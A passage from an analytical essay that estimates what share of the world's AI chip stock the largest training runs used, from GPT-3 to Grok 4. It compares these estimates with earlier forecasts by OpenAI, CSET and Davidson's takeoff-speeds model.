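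The conversion to H100e is also sound. Patel and Nishball give a peak of 6.28 × 10^18 FLOP per second for 20,000 A100s and 9.9 × 10^19 for 100,000 H100s, both in 16-bit arithmetic. An A100 is therefore 0.317 times as fast as an H100, so 25,000 A100s equal about 7,900 H100e, and 20,000 equal about 6,300. The article's headline comparison, in which the H100 cluster is 31.5 times as fast, is unsuitable for this conversion because it compares the H100s' 8-bit speed with the A100s' 16-bit speed. Using it would make GPT-4's cluster look half as large as it was.

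OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the middle of the run fell around the end of June. The older series has 530,000 H100e installed at that point. Joining it to the newer sales data, as in the stock table, gives about 480,000. With a round 500,000 and the same 30% utilisation, the shares are:

- **Capacity share:** 7,900 ÷ 500,000 = 1.6%
- Output of the stock in a year: 500,000 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 31,536,000 seconds = 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP
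- **Yearly-output share:** 2.1 × 10^25 ÷ 4.7 × 10^27 = 0.44%

If the stock was between 250,000 and 1 million H100e and the run used 20,000 to 25,000 chips, the capacity share was between 0.6% and 3.2%. The yearly-output share was between 0.17% and 1.3%, again assuming 20–40% utilisation across the stock.

### How much of the rise is real

Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the yearly-output share rose about ninefold while the capacity share hardly changed. Training GPT-4 took 68 times as many FLOP as training GPT-3, but its cluster was only about 6 times as fast. The other factor of 11 came from training for longer and using the chips more efficiently. The world's AI computing capacity grew 7.6-fold over the same period, slightly more than the cluster's speed did.

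Two large runs from the years in between show how unevenly the share changed. Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG in 2021, and Google trained PaLM around the end of that year. The table uses a world stock of 220,000 H100e for Megatron-Turing NLG and 330,000 for PaLM.

| Run | Chips | H100e | FLOP | Capacity share | Yearly-output share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10,000 V100s | 1,250 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.9% | 0.05% |
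| Megatron-Turing NLG | 4,480 A100s | 1,400 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 0.6% | 0.04% |
| PaLM | 6,144 TPU v4s | 1,700 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| GPT-4 | 25,000 A100s | 7,900 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.6% | 0.44% |

The yearly-output share barely moved for almost two years and then jumped more than fivefold with a single run. The capacity share seems to have dipped and recovered, but the dip depends on GPT-3's uncertain chip count. If GPT-3 used only 3,200 V100s, its capacity share was 0.6%, and that share stayed flat until GPT-4 nearly tripled it.

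Errors in the stock matter less for the trend than for the level, because only an error that differs between the years can distort the trend. If the missing TPUs were the same fraction of the total in both years, leaving them out changes both shares by the same factor. In the worst case, the true stock was half the estimate in 2020 and double the estimate in 2022, and the yearly-output share still more than doubled. The trend in the capacity share is much less certain. The same combination of errors would turn its slight decline into a fall of four-fifths, and the opposite combination would turn it into a threefold rise. Using only the newer sales data, which leaves out chips sold before 2022, would put GPT-4's capacity share at 2.8% and make the share appear to have risen by half since GPT-3.

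The change in capacity share can also be estimated from growth rates for the ten largest models, instead of from two individual runs. Their training FLOP grew 4.2× a year, while the stock of computing capacity grew 2.3×. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest runs became 1.4× longer each year between 2019 and 2025. If utilisation was constant, the capacity share grew by a factor of 4.2 ÷ (1.4 × 2.3) = 1.3, or about 30% a year. With the AlphaGo models included, FLOP growth is 3.3× and the capacity share is almost flat. The share has certainly risen since 2012, when AlexNet used two gaming cards, but the evidence that it rose from 2018 onwards is weak.

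### Why developers could outgrow the chip supply

Training runs could grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips because they started so small. A developer training on two gaming cards can double the size of its run many times just by buying or renting more of the chips that already exist.

According to Epoch AI, a Swiss vision model from December 2012, trained on four graphics cards with about as much computation as AlexNet, drew 1.9 kilowatts during training. GPT-4 drew about 19 megawatts, ten thousand times as much, and its training used about 44 million times as much computation. Computation grew more than power because chips became more efficient, number formats became less precise and training runs became longer.

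Budgets had just as much room to grow. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the largest runs grew 2.4× a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0× to 2.9×). This cost includes only electricity and the value the hardware loses during the run. By that measure, training GPT-4 cost $40 million, whereas buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million.

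The gap between those two numbers explains much of the growth. A developer who rents chips for three months, or shares a partner's cluster, doesn't have to finance the whole machine for one model, because the owner can use it for other work afterwards, as Microsoft could with the clusters it provided to OpenAI. Renting can still be expensive. Cottier and colleagues found that costs were about twice as high on average when calculated from public cloud prices, though large developers usually own their chips or negotiate private terms. But renting let a company with a modest budget use a larger share of the world's chips for a few weeks than it could have bought.

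### The largest machines were elsewhere

In 2020 there were still bigger machines than the one OpenAI used. Pilz and colleagues list Summit, a US government supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as the fastest system for AI at the start of 2019. It had 27,648 V100s, almost three times as many as GPT-3's cluster. That comes to about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or 3,500 H100e. (A footnote in the paper gives ten times as much, but this must be a slip, since it doesn't fit the paper's own comparison with later machines.)

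Summit alone had about 13% of the capacity in Epoch AI's Nvidia series at the end of 2018, and about 5% when OpenAI was training GPT-3. If someone had used all of it to train one model, the largest run's share of capacity would have been far higher. But the US Department of Energy built Summit for research across many sciences, and its users had to share it.

Governments and universities owned about 60% of the AI supercomputer capacity that Pilz and colleagues identified in 2019. The true figure may have been lower, because public institutions disclose their machines more readily than companies do. Pilz and colleagues can't tell whether the early government systems were the largest until 2021 or whether they missed bigger private ones.

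Summit had lost its lead by the time of GPT-4. The cluster OpenAI used to train it in 2022 was more than twice as fast as Summit, which would have needed almost eight months to do the same work at 30% utilisation.

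## 2018 to 2023: early forecasts that runs would outgrow the chip supply

By 2018, the largest runs were growing too fast for the growth to continue indefinitely. Three well-known analyses are relevant to when it would end. The first found that runs could still grow much larger, the second found that they could grow very little, and the third included the largest run's share of the world's computation as a variable in a model of the economy.

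### OpenAI in 2018: room for larger runs

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated the training compute of 15 well-known results, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero. Training compute had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. That is 11.5× a year, which OpenAI rounded to 10×. Each estimate could be off by a factor of two or three, which matters little over a 300,000-fold range.

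Better chips explained some of the growth, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. OpenAI therefore expected cost to become the limit eventually, though it saw no sign of that happening soon. The chips for the largest runs cost less than $10 million to buy. Most AI computation went to inference, so companies could repurpose much larger fleets for training or afford to buy them. The world also spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away".

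At 11.5× a year, the cost of a training run would grow 200,000-fold, from $5 million to $1 trillion, in five years. Cheaper chips would have added about a year. In July 2018, Carey was already asking in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long such growth could last.

The trend stopped almost immediately. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a post that added later runs to OpenAI's graph, found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten. One reason is that the graph ended with AlphaGo Zero, which used an unusually large amount of compute for its time. Epoch AI later estimated growth of 5.3× a year for 2010 to 2024, which corresponds to a doubling every five months. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months instead of every five leads to almost 50 times as much compute.

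OpenAI's argument about supply held up better, although it used the wrong total. The trillion dollars covered all hardware, and AI chips were a small part of it. GPT-4's hardware cost about $800 million, which would have been 0.08% of that budget, but the cluster had about 1.6% of the world's AI chip capacity. So OpenAI was right that the chip supply wouldn't stop larger runs for several years, though it was wrong about how fast the runs would grow.

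### CSET in 2022: every chip by 2025

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended the same trend to show that it couldn't continue. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is 10^15 FLOP per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. If the trend had held, the largest run would have needed just over a million petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2021.

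Lohn and Musser put the increase in training compute from AlexNet to GPT-3 at 600,000-fold, which over about seven and a half years is a doubling every 4.7 months. They nevertheless wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" over that period. They noticed that GPT-3 was well below the trendline, which stood at 20,000 petaFLOPS-days when it came out, and suspected that a slowdown had begun. But they calculated their forecast dates from the trendline, not from actual training runs.

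Cost was the first limit. At Google's cloud prices, a petaFLOPS-day cost about $450 if the chips ran at full speed. A run on the trendline would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021, $13 billion by May 2023 (as much as the search for the Higgs boson), and more than US GDP by June 2026. If the computation a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already.

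**Chip supply** was the second. Lohn and Musser estimated how many AI chips went into data centres each year:

- 123 million GPUs shipped in one quarter of 2021 × Nvidia's 15.23% × 4 quarters = 75 million Nvidia GPUs a year
- 75 million × 37%, the part of Nvidia's revenue that came from data centres = 28 million
- 28 million ÷ 80%, Nvidia's reported part of the data-centre market = 35 million

They assumed that each chip lasted three years and sustained 1.63 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a speed that Nvidia's A100s had reached in experiments. If growth stayed on the trendline, by December 2025 a single run would need every chip in every data centre for three years. Ten times as many chips would postpone this by only a year.

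**Communication between chips** was the third limit. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, so developers had to split them up and pass intermediate results between the parts. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG occupied 280 GPUs. With enough chips, this traffic could slow a run badly, and Lohn and Musser called it arguably the main obstacle to larger models. It proved manageable at the next scale, when OpenAI trained GPT-4 later in 2022 on more than five times as many GPUs as Megatron-Turing NLG had used. Lohn and Musser did not count energy among the three limits, and an endnote treats GPT-3's emissions as small.

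The least accurate input was again the growth of training runs. By August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the trendline had reached about 5 million petaFLOPS-days. GPT-4 took about 243,000, a twentieth of that. The trendline passed 10^26 FLOP in early 2022, but the first model trained with more than that, by Epoch AI's count, was Grok-3 in February 2025. The run predicted for December 2025 was 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP. The 16 million H100e actually running worldwide at that date would need about eight years to complete it at 40% utilisation.

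The supply estimate was also wrong, in the other direction. It put supply at 35 million chips as fast as an A100, or about 11 million H100e, but the world bought about 0.24 million H100e in 2021. Even if the true figure was twice that, the estimate was more than 20 times too high. Much of the error comes from assuming that data centres' share of Nvidia's revenue matched their share of its chips, when a data-centre GPU costs far more than a gaming card. Lohn and Musser acknowledged this, but argued that precision was unnecessary because even a large error would barely change the forecast date.

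That was true of the date but not of the share. They calculated that a model with 100 trillion parameters (weights) would need 83,000 GPUs for a year, which they gave as 0.2% of annual supply. Those GPUs equal about 26,000 H100e, or 8% of all the AI chips running at the end of 2021. The 0.2% figure implied that such a run would leave almost all the world's chips free, but it would have used a far larger share of them than any earlier run.

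In 2025, companies bought 13.7 million H100e, close to the 11 million that Lohn and Musser had assumed for every year. Their estimate was far too high at the start, but they also assumed no growth, and by 2025 the two errors happened to roughly cancel out.

Their forecast for GPT-4, which didn't use the trendline, was much better. They imagined a model with 100 times as many weights as GPT-3 and applied a formula for the least computation needed to train a model of a given size. This gave 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 7,600 GPUs running for a year (2.8 million chip-days). GPT-4 actually took about 2.4 million chip-days, using 25,000 chips for about 95 days. The forecast was partly lucky because two errors partly offset each other. Training took about half the predicted computation, but the chips ran less efficiently than they had assumed.

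CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* also describes the computing power of the largest runs as growing more slowly since the start of the decade, and suggests that demand for the largest models was slowing. Growth was indeed slower than in the 2010s, but at roughly 4× or 5× a year it was still faster than the growth of the chip stock, so the slowdown is poor evidence of weak demand.

### Davidson in 2023: a share with a cap

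Open Philanthropy's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), by Tom Davidson, asks how quickly AI might go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it. In the model, this depends on the "effective compute" of the largest run, which is its physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Spending on the run has two parts:

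spending on the largest run = world spending on computation × fraction of the world's computation in that run

The fraction is close to the share of yearly output but may not be identical. Davidson describes it in one place as a fraction of the world's computer chips and in another as a fraction of its AI chips.

In Davidson's model, the fraction starts to rise quickly once companies and governments "wake up" to AI's economic value, which Davidson assumed happens when AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. It keeps rising until it reaches a cap, and within a few years the largest run uses about 10% of the world's computation. Davidson thought the fraction had room to grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold at the time of writing, but only 10- to 100-fold by 2030.

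Davidson gives two inconsistent figures for how fast the fraction rises, about 3× a year and a growth rate of 72%. The rates in the model compound continuously, so 72% means e^0.72, or 2.1× a year. The full *Takeoff speeds report* supports the lower figure. In it, spending on the largest run grows at 97% while the fraction is rising and at 22% afterwards, so the rise in the fraction accounts for 75%.

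Continuous rates add up, which makes it easy to see what the cap does:

| | While the fraction rises | After it reaches the cap |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on computation | 22% | 22% |
| Fraction in the largest run | 75% | 0% |
| Computation per dollar | 23% | 23% |
| Physical computation of the largest run | 120% (3.3× a year) | 45% (1.6× a year) |
| Software efficiency | 31% | 31% |
| Effective compute of the largest run | 151% (4.5× a year) | 76% (2.1× a year) |

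Davidson rounds the bottom line to 5× and 2.5×, partly because progress in chips speeds up over time. Once the cap binds, the largest run can grow only as fast as the world's computation does, so its growth loses its largest component. How much this matters depends on how much more effective compute AI needs. If doing all cognitive work takes 100 times as much effective compute as doing 20% of it, using a rising fraction of the world's computation could supply much of the increase, and Davidson's simplest calculation gives two to three years. If it takes 10,000 times as much, most of the growth has to come from other sources, and the calculation gives about eight years.

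Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers run the full model with their own numbers. The model also includes the effect of AI on economic growth. If automation raises world economic growth by two percentage points, spending on computation also grows two points faster. Davidson considered this conservative because companies would probably direct AI towards making more chips.

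The model has done worst on chip supply. Its estimates for spending and computation per dollar together imply growth of 1.6× a year. At that rate, the 0.7 million H100e sold by the end of 2022 would have become 2.7 million by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 20 million. Davidson had based the spending estimate on the semiconductor industry's revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. These are reasonable guides to how fast total chip production can grow, but AI chips were a small part of the industry's output, and their makers could expand much faster than the industry as a whole.

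The comparison isn't entirely fair if the model's total includes every computer chip. In that case, a factory that switches to making AI chips adds little to the total but makes it easier for the largest run to take a bigger share of it. A wider total would also explain why Davidson saw so much room for growth. Measured against AI chips alone, GPT-4's share of yearly output was 0.44%, which could grow only about 23-fold before reaching 10%.

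Davidson's model came closer to the record on the growth of the fraction. From 2018 to 2024, the training compute of the ten largest models grew 4.2× a year and the stock of AI computing capacity grew 2.3× a year, so the ratio between them grew 1.8× a year, compared with 2.1× in the model. Davidson's rates for runs and for supply were both too low, and the two errors largely cancelled out. This is only a loose test, because the rates describe a period after the "wake-up", and it isn't clear when that happened or whether it has.

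The 10% cap remains untested, because no recorded training run up to GPT-4 came near it. The cap is a judgement about how much of the world's computation one project could use.

### Fixed supply and unlimited supply

Lohn and Musser's claim that errors in supply hardly matter depends on how fast they assumed runs would grow. At constant utilisation, the time until a run needs every chip is

years = ln(1 ÷ current share) ÷ ln(yearly growth of the share)

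The table applies this to a run that starts with a capacity share of 1%. Run length stays constant in every row except the last, which uses Epoch AI's estimate that runs have been getting 1.4× longer each year.

| Growth of the run's FLOP | Growth of the stock | Years until it needs every chip | Extra years if the stock is really ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5× | None | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 11.5× | 2.3× | 2.9 | 1.4 |
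| 4.2× | None | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 4.2× | 2.3× | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 4.2×, with longer runs | 2.3× | 17 | 8.7 |

Holding supply fixed makes little difference in the first row, because demand grows fast enough to outgrow almost any supply. At the growth rates that developers actually achieved, the same assumption cuts the time remaining by more than half. The date also becomes far more sensitive to the size of the stock, with a tenfold error moving it by almost nine years in the last row, compared with less than one in the first. A forecast can therefore seem robust to errors in supply only because it overestimates demand.

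The opposite mistake is to assume that chips will be available whenever someone is willing to pay for them. OpenAI came close to this in its comparison with the world's hardware budget, which used spending on any hardware to measure how far AI training could expand. That was a reasonable approximation for several years, and a forecast based on new factory construction would have missed the 2023 surge in chip sales.

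The approximation gets worse as AI takes up more of the industry. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, the figure OpenAI had given for all the world's hardware. In 2018, spending on the largest run could grow a thousandfold and still be a small part of the world's hardware budget. Another tenfold increase would bring AI spending to about $10 trillion a year, close to a tenth of the world economy.

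## 2023 to 2025: chip sales surge and runs reach 100,000 chips and more

GPT-4's cluster had about 1.6% of the world's running AI capacity in 2022, and the run used about 0.44% of the computation that all of that capacity could perform in a year. Sales of H100s then surged, and by the end of April 2025 the world's running capacity was about 15 times as large. A run at that date needed roughly 120,000 H100e to match GPT-4's share of capacity.

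Meta published enough information to calculate the share for its largest model of the period. Estimates for the other large runs rely on partial disclosures, satellite images and electricity use. The calculations below, like the one for GPT-4, assume that chips start running one quarter after sale and that the stock achieves 30% of its peak speed.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, in July 2024. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the model's training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Applying the rule of six FLOP per weight per token to its 15.6 trillion training tokens gives the same result. The run used up to 16,384 H100s, two-thirds of those in the cluster. Meta reported a total of 30.84 million H100-hours, equivalent to 78 days on 16,384 chips.

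Meta didn't give the dates of the run. Most of the training data came from before the end of 2023, so a reasonable guess for the run's midpoint is the end of March 2024, when about 2.0 million H100e were running.

- **Capacity share:** 16,384 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.8%
- Output of the stock in a year: 2,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 31,536,000 seconds = 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP
- **Yearly-output share:** 3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 1.9 × 10^28 = 0.2%

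Both are about half of GPT-4's. The capacity share may be slightly too high, because Meta ran part of the training on only 8,192 chips. Meta recorded 54 days of training on the full 16,384 chips, which accounts for 21 million of the H100-hours. If the other 10 million were all run on 8,192 chips, the run lasted 103 days and used 12,500 chips on average, or 0.6% of the stock.

Llama 3.1 can also be used to test the usual way of converting FLOP into chips. At the 40% utilisation that Pilz and colleagues assume, the run should have taken 26 million H100-hours, 14% less than it did. The chips reached 38–43% of their peak speed while training, but unexpected interruptions stopped the run 419 times in 54 days, and Meta counted only a little over 90% of the elapsed time as useful. The H100-hours may also include work after the main training, which the FLOP figure leaves out. The 14% error is small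 compared with the uncertainty in the world's stock of AI chips.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4.5

Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in December 2023, was a larger run than Llama 3.1. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI made the estimate by combining what is known about the hardware with the model's scores on standard tests, and labels it "low-precision". When Epoch AI tried the test-score method on models whose training compute it already knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

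Google didn't disclose how many chips it used to train Gemini Ultra, but electricity use gives a rough estimate. Epoch AI puts the run's power draw at 18 megawatts, compared with 2.0 megawatts for PaLM, which Google trained on 6,144 TPU v4s. If Gemini Ultra used the same kind of chip, it needed about 55,000 of them, or 15,000 H100e. That was 1.5% of the stock around mid-2023, when about 1.0 million H100e were running. The run's share of yearly output was about 0.5%. Both shares could be too high, because the sales data for Google begin around the start of 2023 and may miss many of the TPUs it used.

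The evidence on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, is better for chips than for FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. The chip count comes from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and from an outside estimate. The geometric means of the two ranges are about 63,000 chips and 122 days, which at 40% utilisation gives 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. With 2.8 million H100e running in July 2024, the capacity share was 2.3%, with a range of 1.4% to 3.6%, and the yearly-output share was about 1.0%.

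Epoch AI's list of large models gives a much lower figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also labelled low-precision. This is hard to reconcile with the hardware, because even 40,000 chips running for 90 days would have exceeded it unless they ran at only 21% of their peak speed or less. A third estimate, between the other two, starts from the $200 million that Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses as an illustrative cost for the main part of GPT-4.5's training. At $2 an hour, this buys 100 million H100-hours, enough for 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and a yearly-output share of 0.5%. The estimate from chips seems the best of the three, though OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, so an estimate based on images of a single site could be wrong.

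### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI trained its Grok models at Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Epoch AI, Colossus had a capacity of 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, the month xAI released Grok 3.

Epoch AI gives Grok 3's training compute as 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in one table and 3.5 × 10^26 in another. The second table also lists a power draw of 110 megawatts, five times Llama 3.1's, which suggests that Grok 3 used about 82,000 H100s. If the run used 80,000 to 100,000 chips in late 2024, when about 4.4 million H100e were running, its capacity share was 1.8–2.3% and its yearly-output share was 0.8–1.1%.

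Epoch AI lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, which would be 51 days on all 200,000 chips, and cost $490 million. The run's midpoint was probably around the end of April 2025, when about 7.5 million H100e were running worldwide.

- **Capacity share:** 200,000 ÷ 7,500,000 = 2.7%
- Output of the stock in a year: 7,500,000 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 31,536,000 seconds = 7.1 × 10^28 FLOP
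- **Yearly-output share:** 5 × 10^26 ÷ 7.1 × 10^28 = 0.7%

These two estimates are hard to reconcile. To perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 246 million H100-hours, the chips would have needed 56% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, far above what Meta achieved with the same type of chip on a much smaller cluster. Some of the training may have used 8-bit arithmetic, or one of the estimates may be wrong. Epoch AI derived both from vague public statements by xAI and an assumption about how far the company had scaled up from Grok 3. At 40% utilisation, 246 million H100-hours would give 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP and a yearly-output share of 0.5%.

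The number of chips is uncertain too. At the launch, xAI indicated that Grok 4 had received as much pre-training as Grok 3. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, is the first stage and traditionally by far the largest. Grok 4's additional computation went into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. So xAI may have done much of the work on fewer than 200,000 chips. If the average was 100,000, the run lasted 103 days and its capacity share was only 1.3%.

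| Run | Middle of the run | H100e | FLOP | Capacity share | Yearly-output share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2022 | 7,900 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.6% | 0.44% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Mid-2023 | 15,000 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | March 2024 | 16,400 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.5 | July 2024 | 63,000 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | 80,000–100,000 | 3.5–4.6 × 10^26 | 1.8–2.3% | 0.8–1.1% |
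| Grok 4 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.7% | 0.7% |

On these central estimates, the capacity share rose by about two-thirds between GPT-4 and Grok 4. But the plausible range for GPT-4 is 0.6% to 3.2%, which contains every other capacity share in the table. Assuming a longer delay between the sale and use of chips would raise all the shares, especially the later ones, because the stock of chips was growing faster by then. With a two-quarter delay, GPT-4's share becomes 1.9% and Grok 4's becomes 3.7%.

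### The growth rule with measured rates

Fitted trends are less noisy than individual runs. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×), and that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3× a year since 2022. Training compute depends on how long a run lasts as well as how many chips it uses, so dividing the first rate by the second, which gives growth of about 50% a year, does not measure how fast the largest run's share of the world's chips is growing.

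Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the factors behind the growth in training compute for the largest models since 2018. Chip speed grew 1.41× a year, the number of chips 1.69× and run length 1.53×. These multiply to 3.65×, somewhat less than the 4.17× Epoch AI measured for training compute directly, because different models lack different data. About a third of the growth came from longer runs, which don't require more chips at once. The results changed little when Epoch AI used the top 5 or top 15 models instead of the top 10, although the number of chips mattered somewhat more among the top 5.

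Pilz and colleagues use an earlier estimate for run length, 1.4× a year. With that figure, the growth rule gives:

5 ÷ 1.4 = 3.6× a year for the computing power of the largest run

3.6 ÷ 3.3 = 1.08, or 8% a year for its capacity share

The 8% rise is a small difference between large numbers, so modest changes in the inputs can turn it into a fall. A fourth factor, utilisation, seems to have grown about 1.1× a year, but Epoch AI had data for only 22 models and left it out of the breakdown. Including it changes the result to a 2% fall.

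The 3.3× figure is the more serious problem because it covers only the years since 2022, including the 2023 surge, while the 5× figure covers training runs since 2020. The running stock grew from about 0.14 million H100e at the end of 2020 to 16 million at the end of 2025, or 2.6× a year. At that rate, the share rises by 37% a year.

The largest run's share would rise even faster with the estimates in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI development published in 2025. It estimates that 4 million H100e were available in 2023 and 18 million in 2025, growth of only 2.1× a year. Its 2025 figure is fairly close to the one from sales data, but its 2023 figure is twice as high, which would halve Llama 3.1's share. The sales data seem more reliable for 2023, because Nvidia's revenue limits how many H100s it can have sold, while AI 2027 starts from the area of the chips that factories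 produced.

| Inputs | Yearly change in the capacity share |
|---|---|
| FLOP 5×, run length 1.4×, stock 3.3× | +8% |
| Same, but run length constant | +52% |
| Same, but run length 1.53× | −1% |
| Same, but with utilisation growing 1.1× | −2% |
| Same, but FLOP 4× or 6× | −13% or +30% |
| Same, but stock 2.7× or 4.1× | +32% or −13% |
| Same, but stock 2.6× (2020 to 2025) | +37% |
| Stock 2.6×, run length 1.53×, utilisation 1.1× | +14% |
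| Same as the first row, but stock 2.1× (AI 2027) | +68% |

If the errors in FLOP, run length and stock are independent, combining their published intervals gives a range of about −20% to +50% a year for the change in the share, around a central estimate of 8%. This range doesn't account for the mismatch in dates, which pushes the estimate upwards. The share most likely rose modestly, but the trends can't rule out that it stayed flat.

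The same rule has different inputs for GPT-4 and Grok 4. In the 34 months between the middles of the two runs, the record for training compute grew 24-fold, or 3.1× a year, well short of 5×. GPT-4's run took about 95 days, and Grok 4's took about 51 if xAI used every chip. The capacity share rose about 20% a year, mainly because developers used more chips to do a given amount of work in less time. However, GPT-4 is a poor starting point for a trend because it used eight times as much computation as PaLM, the largest earlier run in the 2022 comparison. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the capacity share grew 7% a year, or 34% a year if GPT-3 used only 3,200 chips.

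### When runs outgrew the stock

Measured in FLOP, training runs clearly grew faster than the world's supply of chips over 2020 to 2025 as a whole. Training compute grew about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, while the running stock of chips grew about 110-fold. Most of that difference had appeared by 2022, when GPT-4's share of yearly output was already nine times GPT-3's.

From the middle of 2022 to the spring of 2024, the stock quadrupled, while the largest known run, Gemini Ultra, used 2.4 times as much computation as GPT-4. A run in March 2024 would have needed about 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP to match GPT-4's share of the stock's yearly output, more than twice what Meta used for Llama 3.1.

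GPT-4.5 and the two Grok models then raised the largest run's share above its level before the decline, if the estimates from chip counts are right. With Epoch AI's lower figure for GPT-4.5, the share recovered a few months later, with Grok 3.

The world's stock of AI chips again grew faster than the largest known training run in the second half of 2025. The stock roughly doubled between Grok 4's training and December, when 16 million H100e were running. By then, a run identical to Grok 4's would have had a capacity share of 1.25% and a yearly-output share of 0.33%, both lower than GPT-4's. A run would have needed about 430,000 H100e to match Grok 4's original capacity share. A developer may have started a run that large without announcing it, but none had disclosed one.

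The claim is much weaker for the share of chips in use. The central estimates were 1.9% for GPT-3, 1.6% for GPT-4 and 2.7% for Grok 4, and each could be wrong by a factor of two or more. The evidence fits a share that moved up and down within a few percent for five years, perhaps drifting slightly upward.

### The largest machines

Data on AI clusters give some idea of how large a run could have been. Pilz and colleagues compiled data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, drawing mostly on company announcements, supercomputer rankings and records of training runs. They included a system only if it had at least 1% of the computing power of the world's fastest when it started operating. They fitted trends to the 57 systems that ranked in the top ten when new.

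The computing power of these leading systems grew 2.5× a year (90% interval 2.4× to 2.7×), as the number of chips and the computing power per chip each grew about 1.6× a year. Systems owned by companies grew 2.7× a year and those owned by governments and universities 1.9×. In March 2025 the largest system was Colossus, with 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and a power requirement of about 300 megawatts. El Capitan, the largest known public system, had 22% of Colossus's computing power.

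The largest machines have grown at about the same pace as the world's stock of AI chips over the long run, and more slowly since 2022. Summit, a US government supercomputer, had about 5% of the stock of Nvidia chips when OpenAI was training GPT-3. Colossus had about 3% of the running stock of AI chips in March 2025. So a developer that trains at a single site can't count on bigger machines to raise its share of the world's chips. It has to devote more of the machine to one run, as xAI seems to have done, or connect several sites.

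The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so its total can't be used as world capacity when calculating a training run's share. The American, Chinese and European systems in it add up to about 1 million H100e, and Colossus alone would account for a fifth of that. Pilz and colleagues found about half of Meta's capacity, none of Apple's, and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. Adding one large system can noticeably change the distribution, but missing small systems has less effect on the measured growth of the leading systems.

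They also compared companies' systems with what the largest runs required at 40% utilisation. The requirement grew 3.4× a year and the systems grew 3.0×, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The 3.0× figure is higher than the 2.7× figure for company systems because it is based on each chip's fastest number format, while the 2.7× figure is based on 16-bit throughout.

The choice of number format also affects the finding that the largest company systems had ten times the computing power that the largest runs needed. For a run in 16-bit arithmetic, the gap was closer to fivefold. It was smaller still for the record-holding runs. Grok 3 would have needed between 1.0 and 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP per second over 100 days, while the first 100,000 chips of Colossus had an 8-bit speed of about 2 × 10^20. The tenfold gap describes the trend fairly but overstates how much spare computing power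 xAI had.

### Why final runs stopped tracking total compute

A developer with more chips doesn't necessarily use them for a larger run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Its computing capacity grew 17-fold in those two years, and its share of the running stock rose from about 7% to 11%. Yet GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5.

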